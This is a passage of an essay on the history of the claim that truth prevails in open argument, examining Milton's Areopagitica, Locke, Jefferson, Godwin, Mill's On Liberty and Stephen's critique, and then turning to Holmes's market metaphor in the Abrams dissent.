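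This argument does not depend on most readers passing the trial. Milton says that God values the growth of one virtuous person more than the restraint of ten vicious ones. By that measure, free reading would be worthwhile if it improved one reader in eleven and left the other ten unrestrained. A government that gave more weight to restraining the ten could accept Milton's whole account of trial and still keep its licensers.

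Milton makes a similar argument about belief. He calls a man who believes something true only because his pastor says so "a heretic in the truth". He describes a rich man who finds religion too complicated, hands it over to a respected clergyman, and gives him supper and a bed in return. He also describes a parish minister who lives off ready-made sermons and would have to study again if a bold new book attacked his doctrines. This is the understanding claim, that the minister will know his doctrine better from having to defend it, even if the new book is wrong and some of his parishioners believe it.

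### Why licensers go wrong

Milton also asks why anyone should trust the licensers who would carry out Parliament's order, unless they have "the grace of infallibility". He expects the work to attract bad candidates, because no one who values his time would agree to read heaps of other people's manuscripts for ever. He adds that the state can choose the wrong licenser as easily as the licenser can misjudge an author. Even a good licenser, he says, has instructions to pass only what people already believe.

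Milton's point about instructions makes the argument much stronger, because it means that the licenser's mistakes will not be random. Suppose 100 manuscripts contradict received opinion, and ten of them are right. A licenser who bans all 100 is correct about 90 of them, but he has kept out every correction. Readers could have discarded the 90 false books once they found the errors, but they cannot learn from the ten true ones that never appeared. Milton writes that a truth, once rejected, often stays lost for whole ages. In Italy he had visited Galileo, an old man held prisoner by the Inquisition for his astronomy.

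But readers who believed all 100 books would gain ten truths and 90 errors, so the argument works only if readers can to some extent tell truth from error. Yet Milton admits that truth, when it first appears to eyes dimmed by "prejudice and custom", looks less plausible than many errors. He means this as a reason to expect licensers to ban it, but he writes "our eyes", and readers have prejudices too. His claim is almost the opposite of Aristotle's remark that true things are easier to believe.

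Milton's best answer is that there are many more readers than licensers. He refuses to believe that twenty men, however able, could have all the judgment in England. When a licenser makes a mistake, the whole country has to live with it, whereas readers may make different mistakes and correct one another. As with Condorcet's voters, this helps only to the extent that readers don't all share the same prejudice.

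### Truth in a thousand pieces

Milton also doubts that any single party has the truth. He borrows the Egyptian myth of Osiris, whose enemies cut up his body and scattered it, and whose wife Isis searched for the parts. Milton writes that Truth came into the world whole with Christ, but after the apostles died, deceivers hacked her into a thousand pieces. Her friends have been collecting the pieces ever since and will not find them all until Christ returns.

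On this account, licensing stops the search while pieces are still missing. Milton thought that the Protestant reformers had recovered some of them, and that anyone who believed the Reformation complete was still far from the truth. He urges readers to keep "searching what we know not by what we know", fitting each new piece to those already in place. He compares the quarrelling sects of London to masons and carpenters, who must split much stone and timber before they can build a temple.

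The image of scattered pieces is hard to reconcile with the picture of truth and falsehood as two fighters. If the pieces lie among many books and sects, both sides of a debate may hold some of them, and silencing the loser sets the search back. Kadue (2023), in *Free Speech and Bad Meats*, argues that the hero of Milton's struggle is a community of readers more than truth itself. Milton describes reading as sorting, digesting and mixing, which Kadue compares to the daily work of a seventeenth-century kitchen. If she is right, truth's success once the censor has gone depends on how well people read rather than on truth's own strength.

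The image also changes the timescale. Milton promises that the search will fully succeed only at the end of the world, a claim no historian could check.

### "A free and open encounter"

In famous lines late in the pamphlet, Milton writes that Parliament does wrong to doubt truth's strength so long as she is in the field. "Let her and Falsehood grapple," he says, and he asks "who ever knew Truth put to the worse" in such a contest. He imagines a writer who has prepared his arguments, calls his opponent out onto the plain and offers him the advantage of wind and sun. Milton considers the opponent a coward if he hides instead behind "a narrow bridge of licensing".

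Milton's conditions for a free and open encounter are fairly definite, and we can check them before anybody knows who has won. The encounter is free if nobody stops either side from publishing. It is open if the author prints his reasons, instead of spreading them privately from house to house, so that others can refute him. Milton adds that England has plenty of people whose profession is to do this, meaning the clergy.

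Read literally, the question "who ever knew" implies that truth has never lost such an encounter, which is a much stronger claim than that it tends to win. Milton himself gives a counterexample some pages earlier. He calls Arminius, the Dutch theologian whose followers broke with strict Calvinism, an acute man who was "perverted" merely by reading an anonymous book he had set out to refute. One could reply that Arminius read the book alone, with nobody there to answer it. But he was a trained theologian who began on the side Milton thought true, and if a book could change such a reader's mind, it is hard to be confident about the rest of the public.

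Milton's confidence in truth comes from his religion. He writes that truth is strong "next to the Almighty" and needs no tricks or licences to win. The words probably echo 1 Esdras, a book of the biblical Apocrypha, in which three bodyguards of the Persian king Darius compete to name the strongest thing. The first says wine and the second says the king. The third says women, but adds that truth is stronger than everything, and the crowd shouts that truth is great.

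Milton says in *Areopagitica* that God gives people reason so that they can choose for themselves. God reveals truth gradually, as people are able to bear it, and raises up able men to oppose false teachers when they are busiest. Milton also thinks that God shows new truths to the English first. Someone who believes this has good grounds to expect truth to win in the end, even if it does badly in the meantime.

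Apart from his appeal to God, Milton says little about why truth should have an advantage. He cites the scholar John Selden for the view that even errors help people reach the truth, once they have read and compared them. That may well be true, but it assumes that the comparison usually favours truth. Milton's other arguments hold up better without God. Licensers will still make mistakes and be biased against new ideas, and people will still understand their beliefs better for having defended them. Licensing will also still fail to keep out bad books. Milton thought it was already failing, because a royalist newspaper attacked Parliament every week despite it. These are reasons to prefer open argument to licensing even if truth wins less than half the time.

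### What Milton would not tolerate

Near the beginning of *Areopagitica*, Milton says that church and state should watch books as they watch men, and do "sharpest justice" on the bad ones. At the end he recommends "the fire and the executioner" for books that prove mischievous or libellous. Dobranski observes that Milton never explains how to tell whether a published book is either.

Whether a censor acts before or after publication does make some difference. A licenser works in private on a manuscript that few others have read. By the time a court burns a printed book, people have read it, perhaps answered it, and can judge whether the court was right. So Milton could reasonably fear the licenser's mistakes more than the court's. But judges make mistakes too, and an author who expects his book to be burned may decide not to publish it at all.

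Milton also limits what the law should tolerate. Just after writing that it is better "that many be tolerated, rather than all compelled", he says that he does not mean "tolerated popery, and open superstition". He adds that no law can permit what is "impious or evil absolutely" against faith or morals. That leaves what he calls "neighbouring differences", which in practice meant disagreements among Protestants. Dobranski agrees that Milton has Roman Catholicism in mind in this passage, but thinks that "tolerated popery" more likely refers to the elaborate church ceremonies that Charles I and his archbishop, William Laud, had imposed.

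Scholars disagree about whether these limits contradict the rest of the pamphlet. Leonard quotes Thomas Corns, who says that the trouble with *Areopagitica* is less its limits than that its arguments "point to complete toleration". If truth always beats falsehood in the open, it will also beat Catholic falsehood, which Parliament then has no need to suppress. Stanley Fish, whom Leonard also quotes, sees no contradiction. Fish argues that every society that protects speech does so for some purpose, and will refuse to protect speech that would destroy that purpose. On this view, Milton never wanted general freedom, and excluding Catholics helps to define the freedom he did want.

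Milton's stated reason fits Fish's reading. He says popery "extirpates all religions and civil supremacies", so he may have thought that Catholics in power would end the argument for everyone else. He could want to exclude them for that reason and still believe that truth usually wins in open argument. But this would at most justify keeping Catholics out of government. It gives no reason to fear that a Catholic pamphlet would beat a Protestant one, and Milton says elsewhere that hardly any ignorant reader was ever seduced by a Catholic book in English without a priest to explain it. The ban on whatever is "impious or evil" seems to protect faith and morals, not the argument about them.

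Fish may well be right about what Milton wanted, but Corns is right about what follows from Milton's argument. An English Protestant could hold the more consistent position in 1644. Leonard mentions that Roger Williams, in a book of that year, extended toleration to Catholics, although he also wanted them "spiritually stoned to death".

### Milton as a licenser

Five years after *Areopagitica*, Milton went to work for the republic that had replaced the king, and he became a licenser. Dobranski writes that Milton regularly licensed *Mercurius Politicus*, one of the government's newsbooks, and that the Stationers' register contains two other entries under his name. The catalogue of The Morgan Library & Museum lists him as the licenser of *Mercurius Politicus* throughout 1651.

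Milton may also have licensed a book that Parliament burned. In 1652 the Commons investigated the Racovian Catechism, a Latin work which denied that Christ was God. The entry for 2 April in British History Online's *House of Commons Journal Volume 7* records that a committee had examined Milton and had a note in his hand, dated 10 August 1650. The House ordered the sheriffs to burn every copy of the book. The Commons journal does not record what was in the note, or that Milton had approved the book. The evidence for his approval comes from a Dutch diplomat, Liewe van Aitzema, who wrote in his own journal that Milton admitted it and said he had once published a tract against forbidding books.

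If Aitzema is right, Milton used his power as a licenser to let a heresy through, which makes him look less hypocritical. Dobranski warns against making too much of this, because Milton never opposed all regulation of printing. But Milton had called licensing the greatest insult anyone could offer to "a free and knowing spirit", and newsbook authors now needed his signature.

### Locke, Jefferson and Godwin

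*Areopagitica* did not persuade Parliament, which kept controlling the press until 1695, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. Its line about truth's encounter with falsehood outlasted its exclusions. Solomon, in *John Milton Areopagitica, 1644*, even credits Milton with the idea of a marketplace of ideas, though the metaphor comes from a much later period. Over the following 150 years, other writers made similar claims for truth and gradually dropped more of the limits.

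The philosopher John Locke was the most cautious of them. In *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), he argued that laws exist to protect people's lives and property, not to settle which opinions are true. Truth, he wrote, "would do well enough if she were once left to shift for herself". He meant that truth would manage if the law neither helped nor hindered it, which is a weaker claim than that truth would win. He added, plausibly, that powerful men have seldom known the truth or welcomed it. Most of his case for toleration rests on other grounds, mainly that force cannot make anyone sincerely believe. Locke still refused to tolerate atheists, or churches whose members served a foreign prince, by which most readers think he meant Catholics.

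Thomas Jefferson drafted the Virginia Statute for Religious Freedom in 1777, and the state passed it in 1786. It declares that "truth is great and will prevail if left to herself", and that she has nothing to fear from error unless people take away her natural weapons, free argument and debate. The words "truth is great" come from the story of Darius's bodyguards. The statute's promise is much bolder than Locke's. It also dropped Milton's religious exclusions, since Jefferson later wrote that the legislature had meant to protect Jews, Muslims, Hindus and unbelievers as well as Christians. The government could step in only when opinions led to acts against peace and good order. The statute kept some of the theology, and begins by saying that God created the mind free.

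William Godwin, a former minister who had lost his faith, made the claim without relying on God. In *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), he held that people act according to their opinions, so better reasoning will make them behave better. Sound reasoning and truth, he wrote, "when adequately communicated, must always be victorious over error". Milton had placed truth second to the Almighty, but Godwin called it omnipotent. John Stuart Mill, who later defended free discussion more cautiously, rejected this optimism.

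### Conditions that make the claim true by definition

It is reasonable to claim that truth wins only under certain conditions. Nobody would expect an innocent defendant to win if he were not allowed to speak. But someone who wants to save the claim can make the conditions stricter each time truth loses, until no defeat would count against it.

We can test Jefferson's version of the claim if interference means legal penalties for opinions. Virginians have argued about religion without such penalties since 1786, and they still hold doctrines that contradict one another. These cannot all be true, so some false doctrines have survived more than two centuries of free argument. A defender might answer that truth needs more time, but then he should say how much. He might also answer that something other than the law has interfered, such as childhood teaching, the wealth of some churches, or prejudice.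 But if he counts every cause of error as interference, he is claiming only that people will not err when nothing causes them to.

Godwin's condition is even easier to stretch. A doctor might explain to 100 patients why antibiotics do not cure colds, and find afterwards that 80 can repeat her reasons correctly but only 60 of those 80 believe her. If adequate communication means that a patient can repeat the reasons, the other 20 show that truth can lose even when it is adequately communicated. Godwin could reply that those 20 cannot really have understood, since otherwise they would have believed her, but then no patient could ever count against him. Ho and Schauer warned that truth could not lose if we defined it as whatever wins. Godwin's reply would keep the ordinary definition of truth but count a hearing as fair only if truth won.

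Godwin did not go quite that far. He explained that adequate communication meant the listener had clearly grasped the truth, not merely heard it. Grasping some truths does seem to be enough to make people believe them. A student who says she follows every step of the proof that there is no largest prime number, but still thinks there is one, has probably missed a step. But when a defendant's friend truthfully testifies that they spent the evening together, a juror can understand him perfectly well and still think he is lying.

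Godwin claimed separately that truth *can* be adequately communicated, and this is the part of his theory that evidence could contradict. The more he requires for communication to count as adequate, the harder his first proposition is to refute, but the less likely the second is to be true. If a patient needs several years of medical school to grasp the point about antibiotics, the doctor may be sure to convince anyone who really understands her, but she will not convince many patients.

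Anyone testing such a claim therefore has to set the condition before the argument begins, by deciding who may speak, for how long, and what the judge must be able to repeat afterwards. If truth then loses, that result has to count against the claim.

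## Did Mill believe that truth triumphs?

As a teenager in 1825, John Stuart Mill wrote that truth, "if it has fair play, always in the end triumphs over error". In *On Liberty* (1859), he called a similar saying, that truth always triumphs over persecution, one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat until they become commonplaces. He defended free discussion as firmly as ever, but most of his reasons no longer required truth to win.

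### The optimism Mill inherited

Mill learned the optimistic view from his father, James Mill, a philosopher who had been secretary to the utilitarian reformer Jeremy Bentham. According to Niesen (2019), in *Speech, truth and liberty*, James Mill argued in an encyclopaedia article on the liberty of the press that everyone must be free to declare any opinion, because nobody can tell in advance which opinions are true and it is dangerous to let anyone choose opinions for the people. He thought that once people had declared their opinions, most would accept the true ones, as long as their interests didn't pull them the other way.

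Samuel Bailey, a Sheffield merchant who published a book of essays on the formation of opinions in 1821, was also optimistic about free inquiry. He argued that people cannot choose what to believe, because belief follows the evidence they have met, so punishing them for their beliefs makes no sense. This is a good argument against punishment, but it doesn't show that truth has an advantage, because misleading evidence produces false beliefs just as involuntarily.

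Niesen calls James Mill's view a "majoritarian epistemology", meaning that it treats the agreement of the majority as a sign of truth. James's son, John Stuart Mill, came to think much less of majorities. He writes in *On Liberty* that on any matter that is not self-evident, 99 people in 100 are totally incapable of judging, and the hundredth is capable only by comparison. If 99 voters tossed coins, the hundredth was always right, and another coin broke ties, the vote would be right only about 54% of the time. If the 99 shared a prejudice instead, the capable voter would never change the result.

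Mill therefore needed another explanation of why people are right as often as they are. His answer was that they can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. They need discussion as well as experience because few facts have an obvious meaning without interpretation. People could improve in this way and still be wrong most of the time.

### When the silenced opinion is true

Mill tries to show, case by case, that silencing an opinion does harm whether the opinion is true, false or partly true.

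If a silenced opinion is true, people lose the chance to exchange an error for a truth. Mill argues that a government can't reliably avoid this by silencing only the opinions it is sure are false, because feeling sure is a poor guide. Every age has held opinions that later ages found absurd, and the causes that make a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. Someone who prevents others from hearing the opposite side is deciding the question for them. Mill concludes that all silencing of discussion is "an assumption of infallibility".

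Mill's main example is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he describes as the gentlest of rulers and perhaps the wisest man of his time. Marcus authorised the persecution of Christians because he sincerely thought that Roman society would fall apart without its old gods. Milton had expected licensing to attract bad licensers, but Mill chooses the best censor he can find in history and points out that even Marcus suppressed a religion that most of Mill's readers believed.

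Some of Mill's contemporaries defended censorship by arguing that certain beliefs were useful, whether or not they were true. Mill answers that the usefulness of a belief is as open to dispute as its truth, so the censor still has to claim he cannot be wrong about it. He adds that the best people think no false belief can be really useful. Niesen finds this implausible, and it is easy to think of exceptions. For example, a frightened patient may recover faster because she overestimates her chances. But Mill's argument that usefulness is open to dispute does not depend on that claim.

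Mill also thinks that freedom to contradict a belief is what entitles us to rely on it. If nobody were allowed to question Newton's physics, he writes, people could not be as sure of it as they are. Physicists kept questioning it, and in the twentieth century they found that it fails for very fast objects and very strong gravity.

This part of the argument supports the comparative claim that open argument does better than suppression. That claim requires discussion to do more good than harm. Suppose a society has 100 settled beliefs, 80 of them true. Through free discussion, people correct five false beliefs but abandon six true ones, so the society ends up with 79 true beliefs. A censor who froze all 100 would have done slightly better. Mill rules this out by saying that wrong opinions "gradually yield to fact and argument". He therefore still relies on truth having a small advantage in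 argument, though he claims only that it works gradually.

### When the received opinion is true

Mill argues that even when the public is right and the dissenter is wrong, the true opinion will become "a dead dogma, not a living truth" if people do not discuss it fully and often. Milton made much the same complaint about people who believe on their pastor's word, but Mill explains in more detail how beliefs decay.

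People who never hear objections to their belief lose its grounds first. Mill writes that a person who "knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that". If he cannot answer the reasons against his opinion, or does not know them, he has no basis for preferring it. He has to hear those reasons from people who believe them and will defend them as well as they can, not just from teachers who summarise and then refute them.

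Later, people lose the meaning of the belief as well. Mill writes that teachers and learners fall asleep at their post "as soon as there is no enemy in the field". His example is Christianity. Christians say that the poor are blessed and that one should give away one's cloak, but he thinks that not one in a thousand judges his own conduct by such rules. The early Christians did live by them, he says, because they still had to defend their religion against opponents.

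The comparison has a serious weakness, because the two groups differed in more than their exposure to debate. Most early Christians had chosen their religion, some at the risk of their lives, while most Victorians had inherited it. People who risk a lot to join a movement are likely to be devoted to it even if nobody argues with them. Mill mentions that later believers have generally inherited their creed, but he does not try to separate the effect of inheriting it from the effect of having no opponents.

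Mill also considers whether ordinary people need to know the objections, or whether it is enough that experts can answer them and everyone else trusts the experts. He replies that the experts cannot know their answers are satisfactory unless objectors are free to say what is wrong with them. This is a good reason to let objectors publish, though most people's understanding would stay the same.

All this supports the understanding claim. Mill expects the number of undisputed truths to grow as humanity improves, and thinks this is mostly good. He does not want error to survive just so that people can test their beliefs against it. But he wants teachers to find a substitute for real opponents, such as the questioning in Plato's dialogues, where Socrates shows people that they do not understand what they claim to believe.

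If such a substitute for real dissenters worked perfectly, a censor could ban false opinions and have schools teach the arguments for them as an exercise. Mill thinks real dissenters do the job better and with less labour, but his claim that dissent improves understanding is by itself a weaker argument against censorship than his point about fallibility.

### Why mathematics is different

Mill grants that students of geometry can understand the theorems perfectly well without ever meeting anyone who denies them. In mathematics, he says, "all the argument is on one side", so a student who has followed the proof has no objections to answer.

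Mill argues that even in the natural sciences, another explanation of the same facts is always possible. People once thought that a burning material released a substance called phlogiston, whereas chemists now explain burning as the material combining with oxygen. A student who has heard only the oxygen explanation does not know why the phlogiston theory is wrong. In morals, religion and politics, Mill estimates that three quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of showing why other opinions only look plausible.

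This is mainly a point about how to teach. Mathematicians still need critics, because a proof can contain a mistake that its author and readers miss. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the error 11 years later. Heawood had a good argument against Kempe's proof, though nobody ever had a good argument that some map needs five colours. Mill wanted the law to protect people who make mathematical mistakes. Niesen reports that in 1865 Mill defended the legal right to say even that two and two make ten, but Niesen doubts that the argument of *On Liberty* supports that right.

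A listener who can check a proof can often tell which side is right. In politics, he has to weigh genuine reasons on both sides, and he may weigh them badly even when both speakers are honest. Mill thinks open argument matters most on questions of this kind, where its results are least certain.

### When each side has part of the truth

Mill thinks it is more common for two conflicting opinions to "share the truth between them" than for one to be true and the other false. On subjects we cannot settle by observation, he says, popular opinions are often true but hardly ever the whole truth. Dissenters usually hold some of the missing truth, though they tend to mistake it for the whole.

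Mill's example is Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the eighteenth-century writer who attacked civilisation as artificial and corrupting. Educated people at the time greatly admired modern science and literature. Mill thinks they were closer to the truth than Rousseau and made far fewer errors. But they had forgotten the value of a simple life and the damage done by society's hypocrisies, and Rousseau's exaggerations forced them to think about both.

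If the contest claim had held here, the better side would have won and Rousseau's opinions would have disappeared, which Mill would have regarded as a loss. Similarly, he says that in politics a party of order and a party of progress keep each other within reason. Very few people can combine what is right in both, so the combination has to come from a struggle between the parties.

The benefit again depends on whether people take the neglected truth from a dissenter and leave his mistakes, or do the reverse. Mill admits that even progress usually replaces one partial truth with another, and that the new one is an improvement mainly because it better suits the needs of the time. His case for partial truths supports the comparative claim, because a censor who silences the weaker side also suppresses whatever it had right. It gives only modest support to the long-run claim.

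### Persecution and rediscovery

The passage about pleasant falsehoods is a reply to Samuel Johnson, the eighteenth-century critic and dictionary-maker. Johnson held that truth should pass through the ordeal of persecution, and that it always does so successfully. On that view, persecuting a new opinion does no lasting harm, because a true opinion will survive.

Mill thinks history refutes the claim that truth triumphs over persecution. He says the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Martin Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. After Luther, persecution destroyed Protestantism in Spain, Italy, Flanders and the Austrian empire, and probably would have destroyed it in England if Queen Mary had lived or Queen Elizabeth had died. Christianity spread through the Roman Empire only because the persecutions were short and far apart.

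The sects on Mill's list disagreed with one another, so they cannot all have been right. The list shows that persecution can stop opinions, but not how many of those opinions were true. That is enough for Mill's argument, because if persecution works on any opinion, true or false, then truth has no special protection from it. He writes that people are often as zealous for error as for truth, and calls it "idle sentimentality" to think that truth has an inherent power, which error lacks, to prevail against "the dungeon and the stake".

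Mill allows truth only one real advantage, which is that people can rediscover it. A government may extinguish a truth several times, but over the ages somebody will generally find it again, until it reappears at a favourable time and gains enough followers to resist further persecution.

Suppose that in any century there is a 50% chance that someone rediscovers a suppressed truth, and that one rediscovery in five escapes persecution. The truth then has a 10% chance of becoming established in a given century, and about a 65% chance over ten centuries. It will probably succeed eventually, but that could take more than a thousand years.

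Rediscovery favours truth only if people rediscover truths more often than they reinvent errors. Mill does not explain why they would. The natural explanation is that the evidence for many truths is still there to be found. Carl Wilhelm Scheele and Joseph Priestley discovered oxygen independently in the 1770s, and if both had burned their notes, another chemist could still have done the same experiments.

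However, some errors come back for a similar reason. The sun appears to go round the earth, so people who have never learned astronomy will keep concluding that it does. Some truths also cannot be rediscovered. If a king murders his nephew and burns the only letter that proves it, later historians may never find out. So the advantage Mill claims for truth is greatest where anyone can repeat the observation, and much weaker in history and criminal trials.

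The passage is about persecution, and someone could consistently believe that truth loses to persecution but wins every fair debate. Mill partly holds this view, since he expects errors to yield gradually where discussion is free, but he never says that they must. He writes that if people keep the debate open, "we may hope" that they will find a better truth when they are capable of receiving it.

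Mill also thought that abolishing harsh punishments was not enough to open the debate. English courts still punished some opinions. In 1857 one sentenced a Cornish man to 21 months in prison for offensive remarks about Christianity, some of which he had written on a gate, although the Crown later pardoned him. But Mill thought social disapproval silenced many more people, because losing one's livelihood is as effective a threat as prison. He says this intolerance leads people to hide their opinions rather than give them up, so the opinions are never properly discussed.

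### Who learns from the argument

Mill also admits that even the freest discussion often makes partisans more sectarian. They reject a truth all the more violently because an opponent has said it. The discussion benefits "the calmer and more disinterested bystander", who listens to both sides.

In the terms of the contest claim, the bystander is the judge. How much good he does depends on how many people are like him. Suppose that 100 people follow a dispute, and that 40 are committed to each side. Of the remaining 20, the better arguments persuade 15 to choose the true side and the other 5 choose the false one, so the true side leads by 55 to 45. But if 50 partisans had started on the false side and 30 on the true one, the same choices by the bystanders would have left the true side trailing by 45 to 55. A bitter quarrel may also turn some bystanders into partisans.

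Mill is not confident that there are many good bystanders. He calls the ability to judge fairly between two sides one of the rarest, especially when only one side has an advocate. He concludes that truth has a chance only in proportion as every side "not only finds advocates, but is so advocated as to be listened to". A law that lets everyone speak does not meet this condition if the bystanders hear only one speaker. Mill thinks there is "always hope" when people have to listen to both sides, and that errors harden into prejudices when they attend only to one.

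### Stephen's objections

The best-known Victorian attack on *On Liberty* was *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873) by James Fitzjames Stephen, a lawyer who had helped to govern India and later became a judge. He gave his chapter on free discussion nearly the same title as Mill's. Like Mill, Stephen was a utilitarian. According to Liberty Fund's *Stephen’s Critique of Mill’s Idea of Liberty* (1993), he valued liberty as a means to the well-being of society and wanted to weigh its advantages and disadvantages in particular cases.

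Stephen denied that anyone who suppresses an opinion must assume he is infallible. We can be sure that London Bridge exists, he argued, whether or not the law lets people deny it. Forbidding the denial would be foolish, but not because it would make us less certain that the bridge exists.

Mill had anticipated part of this. He imagines a critic who argues that governments have to levy taxes and fight wars even though they make mistakes about both, so they should also be able to act on their best judgment about harmful opinions. Mill answers that presuming an opinion true because nobody has managed to refute it is very different from assuming it true in order to stop anyone from trying.

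Turner's (2021) reading in *Introduction* makes the answer stronger. On his account, a censor who bans an opinion indefinitely claims to know better than the people who will have to decide the question in the future, which only infallibility could justify. For example, a ban in 1940 on the claim that cigarettes cause lung cancer might have looked reasonable, because the evidence was still thin. But it would also have kept the public from reading the studies that supported the claim in 1950. Unlike a bad tax, which people can still criticize, a ban on an opinion removes one of the main ways of finding out that the ban was a mistake.

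This is a good answer for questions on which new evidence may appear, but it is less convincing for London Bridge, where the chance of useful new evidence is close to zero. Mill also allowed fallible authorities to silence some speech. In 1825 he saw no reason to permit false statements of fact, and thought that courts could safely decide which ones were false. Turner adds that in 1834 Mill wanted the law to restrict attacks on a person's private life even when they were true. Mill would let a judge punish a man for calling his neighbour a thief, even though the judge could be wrong. So Stephen is right that silencing someone does not always assume infallibility, though Turner's version of the argument still applies to lasting bans on whole doctrines.

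The philosopher Henry Sidgwick reached a similar verdict at the time. His *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* is largely unflattering, according to its abstract, but in it he grants that Stephen found the right arguments against *On Liberty*. Sidgwick thought that Mill had tried to lay down absolute rules that utilitarian reasoning cannot support.

Stephen also argued that discussion can weaken true beliefs. Suppose 100 people believe, correctly, that a vaccine is safe, but only 10 can explain why. After a public debate, 15 have changed their minds, and 50 of the other 85 can now give good reasons. More people understand why the vaccine is safe, but fewer believe that it is. In an epidemic, the loss of those 15 may matter more than the gain in understanding.

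Mill replies that people who hold a belief without reasons will give it up at the first plausible objection, and that a government can seldom keep every objection out. The choice would then be between losing 15 believers in an open debate and perhaps losing 40 later, when a rumour reaches people who have never heard an answer to it. He may be right, but that depends on how well censorship works and how quickly rumours spread, and Mill gives no evidence about either. He also gives no rule for deciding how much understanding would make up for a lost true belief.

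### Do false beliefs gain as well?

If argument keeps true beliefs alive, it should do the same for false ones. Someone whose sect predicts that the world will end next year will know the doctrine better, and probably feel more strongly about it, if he has to defend it every day. Mill comes close to saying this when he writes that even the weaker combatants know and feel what they are fighting for while their creed is fighting for its existence. A false belief can also win converts once people hear about it.

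Mill argues that suppressed heresies survive in small circles, where nobody refutes them. But he admits that suppression keeps them from spreading, and that may matter most when a belief is false and dangerous.

Niesen has a more radical reply. On his reading, Mill in 1859 no longer defended free speech only as a way to produce true beliefs. He also valued thinking a question through for oneself, which has worth even when the opinion under discussion is completely false. The spread of error then does not defeat Mill's argument, since people have still had to think about the question. But this reply is a partial concession, because someone can benefit from thinking carefully about a question and still reach the wrong answer.

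Niesen also argues that Mill's chapter protects opinions, including interpretations of facts, but not plainly false statements of fact. On this reading, someone who knowingly says that an unsafe bridge is safe cannot appeal to the chapter. If Niesen is right, some of the most harmful falsehoods fall outside Mill's argument.

His evidence is partly that Mill never withdraws in *On Liberty* what he had written in 1825, which is weaker evidence than a direct statement. Mill's point about fallibility also seems to apply to facts. Officials can be wrong about whether a bridge is safe, and an engineer who thinks they are wrong should be able to say so. The distinction works better for deliberate lies than for honest disagreements about the evidence.

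Other scholars limit the argument differently. According to Turner, the philosopher Christopher Macleod takes "discussion" in Mill to mean stating and considering claims that can be true or false. On this view, Mill shows only that the pursuit of knowledge is a reason to keep such discussion free, and other reasons, such as preventing violence, may outweigh it. Turner himself stresses that Mill's case depends on the actual effects of discussion. If free discussion sometimes kept people from learning from one another, Mill would have had to take that seriously, although Turner thinks Mill would still have expected most restrictions to make things worse.

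The disagreement comes partly from Mill's wording. Macleod notes in *Truth, Discussion, and Free Speech in On Liberty II* that Mill does not always keep to the claim that free discussion is necessary for knowledge. Even if that claim is true, people could discuss a question freely and still miss the truth.

### Gordon on Mill and the market

Many people nevertheless credit Mill with the marketplace of ideas. The Free Speech Center's *John Stuart Mill* notes that some regard *On Liberty* as the theory's intellectual precursor. Heterodox Academy quotes the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who wrote in *Wired* that the spread of fake news refutes Mill's notion that such a marketplace will elevate the truth. Mill never used the phrase "marketplace of ideas", and the philosopher Jill Gordon argued in 1997 that the metaphor does not fit his views.

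Mises Wire's *John Stuart Mill, “the Marketplace of Ideas,” and Minority Opinion* reports her argument that a market selects what is popular, while Mill cared about what is true. She relies on his discussion of the great political questions, such as equality versus property. Mill says that if either side deserves more than toleration, it is the one in the minority at that time and place. That side should be "encouraged and countenanced" because it speaks for interests that others are neglecting. In an ordinary market, nobody encourages a product that few people want to buy.

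Gordon suggests that a government could help without reducing anyone's freedom, for example by funding alternative media, public radio and television, and political journals with small circulations. A writer for Mises Wire, which belongs to an institute that campaigns for free markets, accepts that Mill wanted special treatment for minorities but dislikes the idea. The writer argues that subsidies force minority opinions on people who do not want them, and that such opinions can find niche markets, as small breweries do.

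Mill thought that the majority needed to hear minority opinions, and the comparison with breweries leaves this out. A small brewery succeeds if it sells to the people who already like its beer, but a minority opinion that reaches only its own supporters does nothing for the majority. On this point Gordon's reading fits the text much better than the market metaphor does.

Her examples of government support go further than Mill's text. He does not say who should do the encouraging, and he is discussing long-standing political disagreements, so the passage does not imply that every unpopular opinion deserves help. At the end of the chapter he asks the public to condemn unfair argument on either side, and to worry most about abuse of people with unpopular opinions, who risk the most by answering in kind. He says the law should not be used against either side. A newspaper editor who gave a fair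 hearing to a view most readers disliked would be doing what Mill asked without any subsidy.

The metaphor also suggests that the better idea should drive out the worse, as a good product drives out a bad one. Mill wanted this only when one side was simply wrong, which he thought less common than each side having part of the truth. The market picture is usually traced to Justice Holmes's dissent of 1919. Ten Cate compares Holmes with Mill in *Speech, Truth, and Freedom* and finds that their defences of free speech rest on fundamentally different views, although lawyers often group them together.

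## How did free discussion come to be called a market?

The market image comes from a dissent that Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1919, when most of his Supreme Court colleagues voted to keep a group of pamphleteers in prison. *Reading Holmes through the Lens of Schauer* (Blasi, 1997) points out that Holmes never used the phrase "marketplace of ideas". Scholars still disagree about whether he thought truth tends to win.

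### The Abrams leaflets

*Abrams v. United States* began in New York City in 1918, during World War I. According to the Jack Miller Center's *Abrams v. United States*, the defendants were radical Jewish immigrants who distributed leaflets denouncing the war effort. The leaflets attacked President Wilson for sending troops to Russia after the revolution and called for a general strike. Prosecutors used the Sedition Act of 1918, which the National Constitution Center says imposed harsh penalties even for insulting the government, the flag or the military. The defendants received sentences of up to twenty years.

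The government could not prove that the leaflets had hindered the military. According to the American Institute in Taiwan's *Introduction to Justice Holmes' Dissenting Opinion on the Abrams v. United States*, the trial judge found that they might have, and seven Supreme Court justices upheld the convictions. The justices applied a test that Holmes had written earlier that year, which lets the government punish words that create a "clear and present danger" of harm. Holmes had just used it to uphold other convictions. *On Liberty* may have helped change his mind. *The Vulnerability of Free Speech Doctrine* recounts that he went back to it at a friend's suggestion.

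Holmes begins the last paragraph of his dissent by conceding that persecution is "perfectly logical" for someone who has no doubt of his premises or his power. But people who have seen time upset "many fighting faiths" may come to think that free trade in ideas serves them better. The "best test of truth", he writes, is a thought's power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". He would let the government step in only when an opinion threatens such immediate harm that there is no time for others to correct it.

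### Evidence of truth, or all that truth means

A test for a disease can be wrong, because its result doesn't determine whether the patient has the disease. If Holmes meant "test" in this sense, acceptance is evidence of truth. But acceptance can be evidence only if people accept true ideas more often than false ones, so this reading depends on something close to the contest claim.

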